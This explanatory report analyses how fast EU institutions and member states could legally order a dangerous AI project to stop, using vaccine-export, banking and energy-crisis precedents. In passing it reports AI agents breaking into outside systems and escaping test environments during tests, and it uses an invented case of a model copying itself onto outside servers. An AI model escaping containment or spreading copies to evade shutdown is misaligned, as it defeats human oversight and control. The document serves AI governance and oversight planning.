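# How fast the EU and its member states could act to stop an AI project in a crisis

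## The two levels of government and how to time an emergency order

An order to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) project in the European Union (EU) could come from the EU itself or from the government of the member state where the company has its offices or computers. This section covers who at each level can sign such an order, and how soon, if officials learn that a project has become dangerous and has to stop within days.

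The question became practical in 2026. That summer, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools and networks) had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Google disclosed a similar incident in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that a European Commission spokesperson, responding to a proposal for slowing AI development, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Whether that is right depends partly on what the law allows and partly on how long officials take to use it.

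### The EU institutions and the member states

The EU is a union of 27 countries that have agreed by treaty to make some decisions together. Its executive is the Commission. According to the European Parliament's *What do the EU institutions do?*, the Commission has one commissioner from each country, and it proposes laws, checks that countries apply them and manages the budget. It can give a company a binding order only where a law already empowers it to. One of its departments, the AI Office, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Claude, GPT and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task.

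The Council of the EU, or "the Council", consists of ministers from the national governments, with different ministers for each subject. Most of its votes need a qualified majority. When the Commission has made the proposal, that means at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament has 720 members, elected directly every five years. Parliament and the Council pass most EU laws jointly. The European Council is a separate body in which presidents and prime ministers meet at least four times a year to set the EU's political direction. They could call for an AI project to stop, but companies would not be legally required to comply.

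Each member state also has its own government, parliament, courts and police. Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, any power that the treaties do not give to the EU stays with the member states, and national security is the "sole responsibility" of each state. So a Commission official who wants to stop a project must first find a provision of EU law that allows it. A national minister also needs a legal basis, but can look for one anywhere in national law, including the rules on public order, buildings and electricity.

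Member states also control the use of physical force. Under Article 88 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Europol, the EU's police agency, may operate in a country only with the agreement of that country's authorities, and only those authorities may use coercion. If a company ignored an EU order, the Commission could fine it, but only national officers could enter the data centre and cut the power.

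EU law still limits what national governments can do. *Art. 72 TFEU as Seen by the Court of Justice* reviews a series of decisions in which the EU's highest court held that a measure does not fall outside EU law merely because a government took it to protect law and order. A company could therefore challenge a national shutdown order under EU law. Military projects are the clearest case of national control, because the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, exempts systems with an exclusively military or defence use, as Digital Policy Alert notes.

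### Standing powers, emergency measures and ordinary laws

An authority can stop something fastest if it already has a standing power, one granted by an existing law, because using it takes a decision but no new legislation. A fire inspector uses a standing power to close an unsafe theatre, as does a minister who issues a ministerial order under a law already in force. The Commission has had such a power over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. That September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The drawback of a standing power is that legislators fixed its scope in advance and may have had some other danger in mind.

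Where no existing power fits, a government can adopt a new emergency measure. Many national constitutions let the government adopt a decree-law at once, which parliament must later confirm. The nearest EU equivalent is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets ministers in the Council adopt economic measures on a Commission proposal without the European Parliament's consent. Calleja, Maxian Rusche and Shipley call these powers "non-legislative emergency powers" in *EU Emergency*.

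The slowest route is an ordinary law. The Commission proposes a text, Parliament and the Council each settle on a position, and their negotiators then meet until both institutions can accept the same version. In the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, the process took an average of 17 months for laws agreed at first reading and 39 months for those that needed a second (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). In that term, 86% of laws were agreed at first reading (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Adoption of OLP acts*, 2025).

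The AI Act took much longer than the average. The dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* run as follows:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the law.
- 6 December 2022: the Council agrees its position.
- 9 December 2023: Council and Parliament negotiators reach a deal after three days of talks.
- 21 May 2024: the Council gives final approval.
- 1 August 2024: the law enters into force.

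That is 1,198 days, or a little over three years and three months, and most of the AI Act's rules still did not apply at that point. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties of general-purpose model providers began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

Ordinary laws can pass faster when nobody opposes them. In 2026 the Council took 108 days to get from its negotiating position to final approval of a set of amendments to the AI Act, many of which postponed deadlines. The best time in an emergency is far shorter. On 13 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the Commission proposed a law to direct EU investment money towards health care and other struggling parts of the economy (Council of the EU, *Coronavirus Response Investment Initiative*, 2020). Parliament used its urgent procedure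 and accepted the Commission's text on 26 March (Council of the EU, 2020). Parliament and the Council adopted the law on 30 March, 17 days after the proposal (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2020/460 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2020). It gave governments easier access to money and met almost no opposition. A law ordering companies to shut down valuable projects would face opponents with lawyers, so 17 days is closer to a minimum than to a likely time for such a law.

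### Timing an order

Emergencies can be compared using two measurements. *Time to order* is the number of days from the event that prompted action to a legally binding order. *Time to effect* is the number of days from the same event until the activity stops in practice. The gap between them can be large because a company may appeal, stall or need a week to comply. If it never complies, the time to effect is undefined.

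The clock has four stages:

1. **Detection** lasts from the event until an authority able to act knows about it.
2. **Legal basis** is the search for a law that permits the order, or the making of one if none exists.
3. **Decision** is the time that the minister, the commissioners or the Council need to agree and sign.
4. **Execution** runs from the signature until the activity stops.

The time to order is the time taken by detection, finding a legal basis and making a decision, and the time to effect also includes execution. In real cases the stages overlap, because lawyers start drafting while investigators are still collecting facts, but separating them helps to show what caused the delay. A standing power shortens the search for a legal basis, sometimes to a few hours, but doesn't speed up detection.

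When a supplier cuts off gas or an army crosses a border, ministers know the same day. With an AI project inside a company, the company's own staff are likely to be the first to notice a problem, and the authorities depend on them to report it. The AI Act does require reports. Under the European Commission's reading, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 computing operations, or of learning that it will. Above that level, the law presumes that a model is among the most advanced. Companies do not always comply. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

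The measured length of an emergency response depends heavily on which event it is counted from, as an invented case shows. On 1 March an unreleased model at a European company begins to copy itself onto outside computers. Engineers notice on 9 March and spend several days trying to fix the problem themselves. On 20 March the company tells the ministry. Government lawyers find a usable law by 22 March, the minister signs an order on 24 March, and the last copy goes offline on 27 March.

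The order came four days after the ministry first knew, which the minister could fairly call quick, but 15 days after the engineers' discovery. Measured from the first copy, which set off the other events, the time to order was 23 days and the time to effect was 26. The first 19 of those days passed before the ministry knew. A faster minister could have saved two days at most, whereas a company that reported on the day its engineers noticed would have saved 11. A comparison of two real governments would be misleading in the same way if one count started at the event and the other at the first official meeting, because the second government would look faster even if it was not.

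### What "stopping" an AI project can mean

Stopping an AI project can mean removing a model from the market, shutting down a model that a company uses internally, or halting a training run. EU law covers some of these acts better than others.

Removing a model from the market means that the provider stops offering it to customers in the EU, whether through an app, a cloud service or a download. The AI Act fits this case best. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, described the Act as "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market. After withdrawal, the company can still use the model itself and sell it outside the EU, and customers who have downloaded a copy still have it.

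Shutting down a model in internal use would reach further. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, uses "internal deployment" to mean a developer making a model or system available within its own organisation. The practice is common. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Companies can also use such models to design and train their successors, and some researchers expect this to lead to a takeoff, a transition from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. A dangerous project might therefore never have had an outside customer.

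Whether the AI Act covers internal use is an open question, and Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI *system* into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for one's "own use in the Union". But the corresponding rule for general-purpose *models* mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo replies that companies seldom run a bare model but build it into a system with tools and permissions, and that once the system is in service, the model inside it should count as on the market too. On this reading, the Act covers internal use unless the company developed and deployed the AI solely for scientific research and development. That exception could matter a great deal for models that do AI research, since a company might well argue that they serve only this purpose.

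The Commission takes a middle position. Its *General FAQ* treats internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The FAQ adds that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It is also unsettled what "in the Union" would mean for a model that runs on American servers and that only a few employees in Europe can access.

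Halting a training run means interrupting the computation, often weeks or months long, that produces a model. This is physically simple because the operator only has to end the job, but the order would also have to forbid a restart, since developers save copies during training and can resume from the latest one. It is the hardest case for Brussels legally. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists research, development and prototyping before release among the exemptions from the AI Act, and Apollo Research likewise concludes that work before any deployment does not by itself trigger the Act. Yet the Commission told Soares that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

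Both statements can be true, because a company that sells a model in the EU may have duties that date back to the model's training, while a model that never leaves the laboratory may create none. But officials would have to act before they knew which case applied. Gori told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. The lawyers cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, took the firmer view that the research exemption puts testing beyond those powers.

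A national order aimed at a building or its power supply would not depend on these definitions, but it would need a basis in national law. In the invented case above, a Commission order withdrawing the model from the market would have had no effect, however early it came, because the company had never put the model on sale.

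## What the Commission can order alone: vaccine exports in 2021

In January 2021 the Commission issued a binding order on vaccine exports eight days after AstraZeneca said it would deliver far fewer doses of its COVID-19 vaccine than the EU expected. From 30 January, companies needed a permit to export COVID-19 vaccines to countries including Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia. Neither Parliament nor the Council had to vote, because an existing law on exports gave the Commission the power. The order was an *implementing act*, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under an existing EU law, normally after a committee of member states has voted. In this case the Commission did not wait for the committee's vote.

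### Eight days in January

- Friday 22 January: AstraZeneca tells EU officials that production problems will cut its first-quarter deliveries by 60%, to 31 million doses, according to Reuters' *AstraZeneca to cut EU's COVID-19 vaccine deliveries by 60% in first quarter* (2021).
- Monday 25 January: Health commissioner Stella Kyriakides, in *Press statement by Commissioner Kyriakides on vaccine deliveries*, calls the new schedule unacceptable. She proposes that companies give early notice of vaccine exports.
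- Tuesday 26 January: A Commission spokesman says of the plan, "This is not about blocking, this is about knowing." That night AstraZeneca's chief executive tells newspapers that the contract promised the EU only "best efforts".
- Wednesday 27 January: France and Germany tell a meeting of EU ambassadors that they want controls on exports, and Commission officials start work on a permit system.
- Friday 29 January: The Commission adopts a text "in principle", in English only, and retracts part of it that night.
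- Saturday 30 January: The corrected regulation appears in the EU's Official Journal and enters into force.

The company itself told the authorities, so detection took no time. The legal basis was also easy to find, since the Commission had used the same power for masks and other protective equipment in March 2020. Most of the delay came from deciding what to order. Until Wednesday the Commission's public position was that companies would only have to report their exports. According to *The vaccines, the Commission and the NI Protocol*, an account by the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, officials in the trade department had resisted getting involved, and their most senior official is said to have had grave reservations. By Wednesday morning it was clear inside the Commission that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, wanted something stronger than a reporting requirement. The regulation was in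 force three days later.

### The power in Article 5

The Commission took its power from Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/479* (2015). The regulation's general rule is that exports are free, and Article 5 is an exception. The Commission may require a permit for exporting a product to prevent or remedy "a critical situation" caused by a shortage of essential products, if the EU's interests call for immediate intervention. It can act on its own initiative. If a member state asks it to act, it must decide within five working days.

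The regulation covers both industrial and agricultural goods, and does not list the essential products or define a critical situation, so the Commission could apply it to a vaccine that did not exist when legislators wrote it. But the regulation does fix the remedy in advance. Article 5 allows the Commission to control exports, but not to seize doses or order a factory to make more.

If the matter had not been urgent, the Commission would have had to send its draft to a committee of national officials. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), which governs such committees, the chair normally gives members at least 14 days before a meeting. If a qualified majority then votes against the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it, but can amend it or take it to an appeal committee.

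In urgent cases the Commission can skip that prior vote. The measure applies immediately, and the Commission has up to 14 days after adopting it to put it before the committee. If a qualified majority rejects it, the Commission must repeal it at once. Member states can therefore still overturn the measure, but they can't use the procedure to delay it.

An urgent measure under Article 5 lapses after six weeks unless the Commission has replaced it through the ordinary committee procedure. Other urgent implementing acts can normally last six months. The shorter limit stops the Commission from using an emergency to keep a restriction that member states would have refused. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/442* (2021) replaced the emergency measure on 13 March without a gap, and later extensions kept the permit system in place until the end of the year.

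The law also allowed national governments to restrict exports themselves to protect health or public security. Belgium had already notified an emergency measure when the European Commission published its *Questions and Answers* (2021), in which it "strongly" discouraged other governments from doing the same.

### Who handled the requests

National authorities ran the export permit system under rules the European Commission set in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* (2021). A company applied to the member state where it made the vaccine. That country's authority had two working days to draft a decision, or four in exceptional cases, and emailed the draft to the Commission. If the Commission disagreed, it had one working day to issue an opinion, which the member state had to follow. The exporter had to show the permit before the goods could leave.

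This let the Commission make the final decision without needing officers of its own. Delay also favoured the authorities, because the doses stayed in the EU while officials considered an application.

At first the authorities refused no requests. By 10 February they had granted 37 permits for 21 countries, a Commission spokeswoman told Reuters. The only refusal came from Italy, whose Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the case in *Request for authorisation to export COVID-19 vaccines filed by AstraZeneca* (2021). AstraZeneca applied on 24 February to send 250,700 doses to Australia. The ministry had approved the company's earlier requests to export small research samples. This time it consulted other Italian authorities and proposed a refusal on 26 February. The Commission agreed, and Italy gave notice of the decision on 2 March. It argued that Australia was not a "vulnerable" country,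 that vaccines were scarce in Italy and the EU, and that the shipment was large compared with the deliveries they had received. Australia asked the Commission to review the decision, but its health minister said the country's plans for the coming weeks did not depend on the shipment, BBC's *Covid* reported.

The refusal took six days from application to notification, including a weekend. Those doses were the first that the new rules visibly stopped, 39 days after AstraZeneca announced the shortfall. But every exporter covered by the rules had needed a permit since the eighth day, so the time to effect was eight days if that requirement counts as stopping exports, and 39 if only a refusal does.

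Measured by refusals, the system hardly restricted trade. After six weeks the authorities had approved 249 requests for about 34 million doses (European Commission, *Commission extends transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines*, 2021). On 24 March the Commission tightened the criteria. Authorities now also had to consider whether the destination restricted its own exports and whether it was better off than the EU, and 17 previously exempt countries came under the rules (European External Action Service (EEAS), *Commission strengthens transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines*, 2021). By 12 October, member states had approved more than 2,700 requests for 832 million doses and rejected only one, from before the change (EEAS, *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world*, 2021). The blocked doses amounted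 to about 0.03% of those approved.

These totals leave out shipments for which companies never sought a permit. The Business Standard's *EU denies blocking 3.1 million AstraZeneca shots to Australia* reported that the EU's position had led AstraZeneca to hold back some requests. An Australian government source put the number of blocked doses at 3.1 million, while the EU denied blocking them. The permit system therefore prevented more than one shipment, but the official figures cannot show how many more.

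### The Northern Ireland mistake

The text the Commission adopted on the Friday afternoon contained a serious mistake. Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom, but a protocol to the Brexit agreement keeps it under many EU rules on goods, which avoids a customs border on the island of Ireland. Late in the week, Commission officials noticed that a company might send vaccine to Northern Ireland without a permit and then on to Great Britain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), as adopted "in principle", closed this gap by treating shipments to Northern Ireland as exports. Because the protocol prohibits such restrictions, the text invoked Article 16, a safeguard clause meant for serious difficulties. The Commission was setting aside part of a border arrangement that had taken diplomats years to negotiate, and it had not consulted London or Dublin.

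Few people had much chance to object. RTÉ's sources said that the draft sent to commissioners' offices on Friday morning did not mention Northern Ireland. The final version went out by email that afternoon, and nothing in the subject line indicated that it concerned Ireland. The Commission was using its written procedure, under which a text passes if no commissioner objects before a deadline. According to The Irish Times' *How European Commission made blunder of Northern Ireland protocol*, commissioners had about half an hour.

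The Irish government learned of the clause from the media. Micheál Martin, the prime minister, telephoned von der Leyen, and by 9.30 that evening, Irish time, the Commission had dropped the clause. Its *Commission statement on the vaccine export authorisation scheme* (2021) confirmed that it was "not triggering the safeguard clause". The political damage continued after the reversal. DW's *Northern Ireland leader urges removal of Brexit protocol* (2021) reported that the head of Northern Ireland's government called on Saturday for the whole protocol to be removed. In February von der Leyen said that she deeply regretted the episode.

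The overnight rewrite left smaller errors in the published regulation. The introduction gives the day after publication as the date of entry into force, but the binding article gives the day of publication. According to the introduction, member states should ask for the Commission's opinion in advance, but the article on procedure requires an opinion only when the Commission disagrees. Neither error seems to have mattered for vaccines, but a company fighting a shutdown order in court would probably use any contradiction it could find.

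The rushed review saved almost no time. The faulty text was due to take effect the day after publication, and the corrected one took effect on 30 January, no later than the faulty one could have. A few more hours of checking on Friday would not have delayed it. The Commission also had people who understood the protocol, but SupplyChainBrain's *Faced With a Vaccine Emergency, the EU Made an Enemy of Everyone* (2021) reported that officials who had negotiated the Brexit agreements were "barely consulted". Under the procedure, silence counted as consent, though many of those who stayed silent had probably not read the clause.

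The Commission could also undo this mistake before it affected any shipments. Mistakes in an order against an AI company might be harder to reverse. If officials wrongly halted a training run, the company would lose mainly time and money, but withdrawing a model that hospitals relied on could harm patients within hours. An order that was too narrow might be the worst mistake, because if it covered only the company's main data centre, a copy of the model running elsewhere could spread before anyone corrected the text.

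### Banco Popular: one night in June 2017

EU authorities have acted much faster than this. On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that Spain's Banco Popular was failing or likely to fail. By the next morning Banco Popular belonged to its competitor Santander.

The authorities used a 2014 law that set up a common system for *resolution*, in which public authorities take charge of a failing bank and sell, divide or restructure it without waiting for an ordinary insolvency. The night went as follows:

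1. The ECB found that Popular would soon be unable to pay its debts as they fell due. Popular's own board had reached the same conclusion that day.
2. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, checked the other two legal conditions. No private solution could prevent the failure in time, and resolution was in the public interest.
3. The Spanish resolution authority, known as the FROB, collected bids for the bank. Santander offered one euro.
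4. The Board adopted a plan that wiped out the shareholders and the holders of the riskiest bonds, and transferred the bank to Santander.
5. The Commission endorsed the plan early on 7 June, and the FROB carried it out. Customers kept their accounts.

The order was issued and took effect less than a day after the ECB's finding. The authorities decided in one night because they had spent months preparing. The Board had drawn up a resolution plan in 2016, hired a firm to value the bank in May, and told the FROB on 3 June to start looking for buyers. The emergency was also much older than the finding. Popular had reported a loss of about €3.5 billion for 2016, and customers had withdrawn large amounts during the spring. The bank had been looking for a buyer for weeks, so Santander already knew a good deal about it.

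The trigger also saved time because the law specified that the ECB would normally make the finding and what it should look for. In the vaccine case, commissioners and governments spent several days debating what kind of measure they wanted. The Board could also make the finding itself if it told the ECB it intended to and the ECB did not act within three days. Aviation has a similarly direct trigger, and the EU's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days after a fatal crash in March 2019.

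The Commission had 24 hours after receiving the Board's plan to endorse it or object, which left very little time to stop the sale. In the first 12 hours it could also ask the Council to object, for example because resolution was not in the public interest. Former shareholders and bondholders could go to court only after the sale. The EU's General Court dismissed the leading cases in 2022, five years later.

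The prepared plan was of limited use because its preferred method, turning creditors' claims into shares, would have strengthened the bank's accounts but not supplied the cash it needed that week. The Board chose a sale instead. It could still use what it had learned about the bank and its experience of working with the Spanish authority.

### What a power to halt AI would need

To match the Popular case, a law on halting AI would have to name an authority and give it a test it could apply in hours. A test such as "the developer cannot shut down every running copy" would be closer to the ECB's, because officials can check it. "The model is dangerous" would be too vague, since experts could argue about it for weeks. Legislators could add a broader power for any critical situation, modelled on Article 5, to cover dangers that the narrow test missed, though officials would probably use it more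 slowly.

An authority can make little use of a good test if it lacks current information. Banks send the ECB regular figures, and the ECB can demand more when a bank gets into trouble. To avoid relying on companies' own incident reports, an AI regulator would need continuing access to security alerts and records of large training runs, and the right to send inspectors.

Officials would also need a plan for each major developer, setting out where its models run, who can switch them off, where the saved copies are, and which essential services would fail if the models were switched off. Lawyers could write most of an order in advance, with blanks for the facts. This would also be the best protection against another mistake like the Northern Ireland clause, because specialists would have read the difficult parts before the emergency. The Banco Popular case shows that such a plan should offer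 several options, since the crisis may not take the expected form.

The time for objections could be 24 hours, as in the banking law, or shorter. But at least one lawyer and one technical expert should have to approve the final text explicitly. Silence may well mean agreement if officials already know the case, but those who have just been emailed about it may not have opened the message.

Vaccine doses also could not leave the EU without a permit, whereas a model would keep running while the authorities decided whether to stop it. A fast power would therefore need a provisional halt that applied as soon as the authority made its finding, before the full decision. An automatic expiry date, like the six weeks for export controls, would limit the damage from a false alarm and bring the member states back into the decision. A national authority would have to be on call to carry out the order,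 as the FROB was in Spain, with the right to enter a data centre if the company refused to comply.

Even then, a company might not cooperate as Popular did. Popular's board agreed that the bank was failing, and the authorities had a buyer who could keep it open. The owners of an AI project might insist that it was safe, and the authorities could not rely on a buyer to make it safe. Unlike vaccine doses or a bank, an AI model can also be copied, so the owners could send a copy to a server outside the EU while officials were still drafting the measure.

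## What needs the member states' agreement: the energy regulations of 2022

An old trade law let the Commission control vaccine exports by itself. When Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, no existing law let the Commission make governments save gas or take a share of energy companies' profits. It needed the member states' agreement, which it sought under Article 122, the treaty provision for emergency economic measures. The Council adopted five energy regulations under that article between August and December. The fastest took 16 days from proposal to adoption, but by then 162 days had passed since Russia invaded Ukraine.

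### How Article 122(1) works

Article 122 has two paragraphs. The second lets the Council give EU money to a country in serious difficulty. The first is broader. It lets the Council take "measures appropriate to the economic situation", and gives a serious shortage of some product, such as energy, as its main example. The procedure has few steps:

1. The Commission proposes a measure. Ministers can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons.
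2. National officials and ambassadors negotiate over the text. The Commission can change its proposal at any time to win votes.
3. The Council votes by qualified majority, either at a meeting or in writing.
4. If ministers want a change that the Commission rejects, all 27 must agree to it.
5. The regulation appears in the Official Journal and usually enters into force the next day.

The European Parliament has no vote on measures under Article 122. The treaty requires the Council to inform Parliament only about financial assistance under the article's second paragraph, as Mańko points out in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Article 122 TFEU as a Legal Basis for Energy Emergency Measures* (2022) therefore overstates its role by describing Parliament as "merely informed". National parliaments normally get eight weeks to examine a draft EU law, but not in this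 case, because Article 122 measures are formally not legislation.

No single country can veto a measure, although the 1957 version of the article required unanimity. To block one today, opponents need either 13 countries or at least four that together have more than 35% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of the population, so they would need only two more countries, one of them the size of Belgium. If an AI developer had its headquarters in France, the French government could not block a measure against the developer by itself, but it might well find enough allies.

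The Commission has more influence over the outcome than one would expect from the voting rule. In late September 2022, fifteen governments wrote to it asking for a cap on gas prices. It proposed one on 22 November, but with conditions so strict that even the record prices of August would not have triggered the cap.

The unanimity rule for amendments also strengthens the Commission's position. The Commission's first energy proposal that year would have let it declare an alert that made gas savings compulsory. Governments wanted to make that decision themselves. Hungary opposed the whole regulation, so the other governments could not have forced this change through, and the change passed because the Commission accepted it. Ministers who thought a draft order against an AI company was too weak would likewise need either unanimity or the Commission's agreement to strengthen it.

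### The five regulations of 2022

| Regulation | Proposed | Political agreement | Adopted | In force | Days from proposal to adoption | Days from invasion to proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/1369: lower gas demand | 20 July | 26 July | 5 August | 9 August | 16 | 146 |
| 2022/1854: electricity prices and energy profits | 14 September | 30 September | 6 October | 8 October | 22 | 202 |
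| 2022/2576: joint gas buying | 18 October | 24 November | 19 December | 30 December | 62 | 236 |
| 2022/2577: faster permits for renewable energy | 9 November | 24 November | 22 December | 30 December | 43 | 258 |
| 2022/2578: gas price cap | 22 November | 19 December | 22 December | 1 February 2023 | 30 | 271 |

Ministers agreed on the gas demand regulation in six days. Russia had reduced flows through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany, in June, and many governments feared that it would not restart the pipeline after maintenance in July. They also had reason to hurry, because gas saved in summer could be stored for the winter. The regulation was also undemanding, with a voluntary target of cutting gas use by 15% and exceptions for islands and other countries whose savings would not have helped their neighbours. It took another ten days to prepare the final text and hold a written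 vote, in which Hungary and Poland voted against the regulation.

The electricity regulation was more intrusive. It required governments to cut peak-hour demand by 5%, capped the revenues of many power producers and introduced a "solidarity contribution", in effect a windfall tax on oil, gas, coal and refinery companies. It still took only 22 days. One reason is that at an emergency meeting on 9 September, five days before the proposal, ministers had told the Commission what they wanted, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council agrees on emergency measures to reduce energy prices* (2022).

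The three later regulations took longer mainly because governments tied them together. By 24 November ministers had agreed on the content of the rules for joint gas buying and for permits. Several countries refused to let these pass until there was also a deal on the price cap, which Germany and the Netherlands distrusted. The gas-buying regulation spent 25 of its 62 days waiting for the price cap, and the permit regulation spent 28 of its 43. Governments could delay an AI measure in the same way, by withholding their votes to get something else they wanted from the EU.

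Most of the delay came before the Commission proposed anything. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on coordinated demand reduction measures for gas* (2022) records that EU leaders called for a plan to deal with gas disruptions on 30 and 31 May. The Commission took 50 days to respond with a proposal, three times as long as the Council then took to adopt it. The electricity regulation came later still. The introduction to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/1854* (2022) dates very high electricity prices from September 2021, about a year before the regulation was proposed.

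Russia reduced gas deliveries in stages, so the invasion may be too early a starting point. The first regulation took about seven weeks from the Nord Stream cuts in mid-June, which is still far longer than the eight days in the vaccine case.

The regulations were also slow to change anything in practice. The main duties in the electricity regulation began on 1 December, 78 days after the proposal. The price cap was never used. It could not operate until 15 February 2023, by which time gas cost less than €60 per megawatt-hour, a third of the level that would have triggered it. Under the voluntary gas target, EU consumption from August 2022 to March 2023 was about 18% below its five-year average, but high prices and a mild winter would have reduced demand anyway. The Council never declared the alert that would have made the savings compulsory.

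### Faster and slower uses of Article 122

The fastest important use of Article 122 was during the euro crisis. On Sunday 9 May 2010, with investors losing confidence in several governments' debts, the Commission proposed a fund that could lend up to €60 billion to countries in trouble. Finance ministers agreed that night, before Asian markets opened, and the Council adopted the regulation on 11 May. The fund was financial assistance under the article's second paragraph, but the Council votes the same way under the first. So the procedure can take two days if ministers fear the immediate consequences of delay.

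Repeating an earlier decision is also quick. When the Commission proposed on 20 March 2023 to extend the gas savings target, governments agreed in eight days and the extension was in force on 1 April, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council formally adopts 15% gas demand reduction target* (2023).

In 2025 the EU used Article 122 for defence. The Commission proposed Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a €150 billion programme of loans for buying weapons, on 19 March, and the Council adopted it on 27 May. Eunews reported that Commission president von der Leyen had chosen Article 122 to speed up the programme, but it took 69 days, longer than any of the 2022 energy regulations. Governments had to agree on who could receive the money and how much of a weapon could come from outside Europe, and no event gave them a deadline.

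The December 2025 measure on Russian assets is a closer precedent for an order against a company. Since 2022, EU sanctions had frozen about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, most of it at Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium. Member states had to renew the sanctions unanimously every six months, so a single government could have released the money by refusing. On 3 December the Commission proposed using Article 122 to ban the return of the money. The Council adopted the ban nine days later by qualified majority, with Hungary and Slovakia voting against.

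The Council adopted that regulation in less than two weeks, over the objections of two governments, and it restricted what private companies could do. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The money was already frozen, so the Council only had to keep it frozen, and lawyers had been arguing over it for years. A running AI system is harder to contain, and officials would probably know much less about it.

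The Commission may also choose to wait, as the energy crisis of 2026 shows. Prices rose sharply after the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a sea route for much of the world's oil and gas. But the Commission's draft plans in April avoided the price caps and windfall taxes of 2022, according to Business Recorder's *Europe readies response to second energy crisis in four years* (2026). In OE Digital's *EU Plans Measures to Tackle New Energy Crisis*, officials explained that national governments controlled many of the useful powers, such as subsidies and tax cuts, and that the shock could last for months, so it seemed wise to save stronger measures for later.

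By October gas prices were about 140% higher than in late February. EU leaders agreed that month to release oil reserves, relax limits on national subsidies and postpone rules on methane, according to The Brussels Times' *Soaring energy costs push EU to release oil reserves, delay regulations* (2026). The windfall tax was still under discussion in late November, when Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026) described a study of how the EU could design one without unanimity. Holding back stronger measures is defensible when a crisis gets worse gradually, but officials might lose the chance to stop an AI project before they were sure they needed to.

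### Passing the rules in advance

The Council could save time by adopting the rules in advance and leaving only the decision to activate them for the emergency itself. The gas regulation worked this way, setting a voluntary target that the Council could make compulsory by a further vote. In September 2026 Euronews' *Brussels seeks power to order electricity demand cuts in energy crisis* (2026) reported that the Commission was seeking a broadly similar power over electricity use, which could in principle affect data centres.

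The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act is the most general example. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, after governments had closed borders and hoarded supplies during the pandemic. Parliament and the Council adopted it just over two years later as an ordinary law, and it has applied since 29 May 2026. The Act creates an "emergency mode" for crises that seriously disrupt the movement of goods, services or people within the EU. Only the Council can activate it, on a Commission proposal, for up to six months at a time.

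The activation vote could be quick, because ministers would not have to negotiate the powers. But the powers would be of little use against a dangerous AI project. In emergency mode the Commission can ask companies for information about their stocks and production, ask them to prioritize certain orders, and buy goods on behalf of governments. Emergency mode also limits how far member states may restrict trade with each other. Legislators designed these measures to keep the economy running, and the Act contains no general power to shut down a service or a computer.

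An AI version would need different powers but could copy the trigger. Legal opinion is divided on whether the Council could create it under Article 122, without Parliament. The Council's lawyers say that measures under the article's first paragraph must be temporary. But as Mańko notes, the Council has already used that paragraph for two permanent frameworks, on emergency aid within the EU and on medical supplies in a health crisis. Defenders of these frameworks say a framework may be permanent as long as each activation is temporary.

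### Could the Council use Article 122 to halt AI work?

Suppose the Council had no such framework and wanted to stop a project directly. Its lawyers could argue as follows:

1. The project is causing severe economic difficulties in the EU, or threatens to.
2. The situation is urgent, and ordinary procedures could not deal with it in time.
3. The halt is temporary.
4. The Council may therefore order it as a measure "appropriate to the economic situation".

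The Council could easily support a claim of economic difficulty if AI agents had already disrupted banks or power grids. The treaty mentions shortages only as an example, and in 1972 the EU's highest court held that the Council had wide discretion under the article's predecessor. The Council also does not have to wait until the situation is at its worst. It based the electricity regulation partly on a "serious risk" that the situation would deteriorate over the winter.

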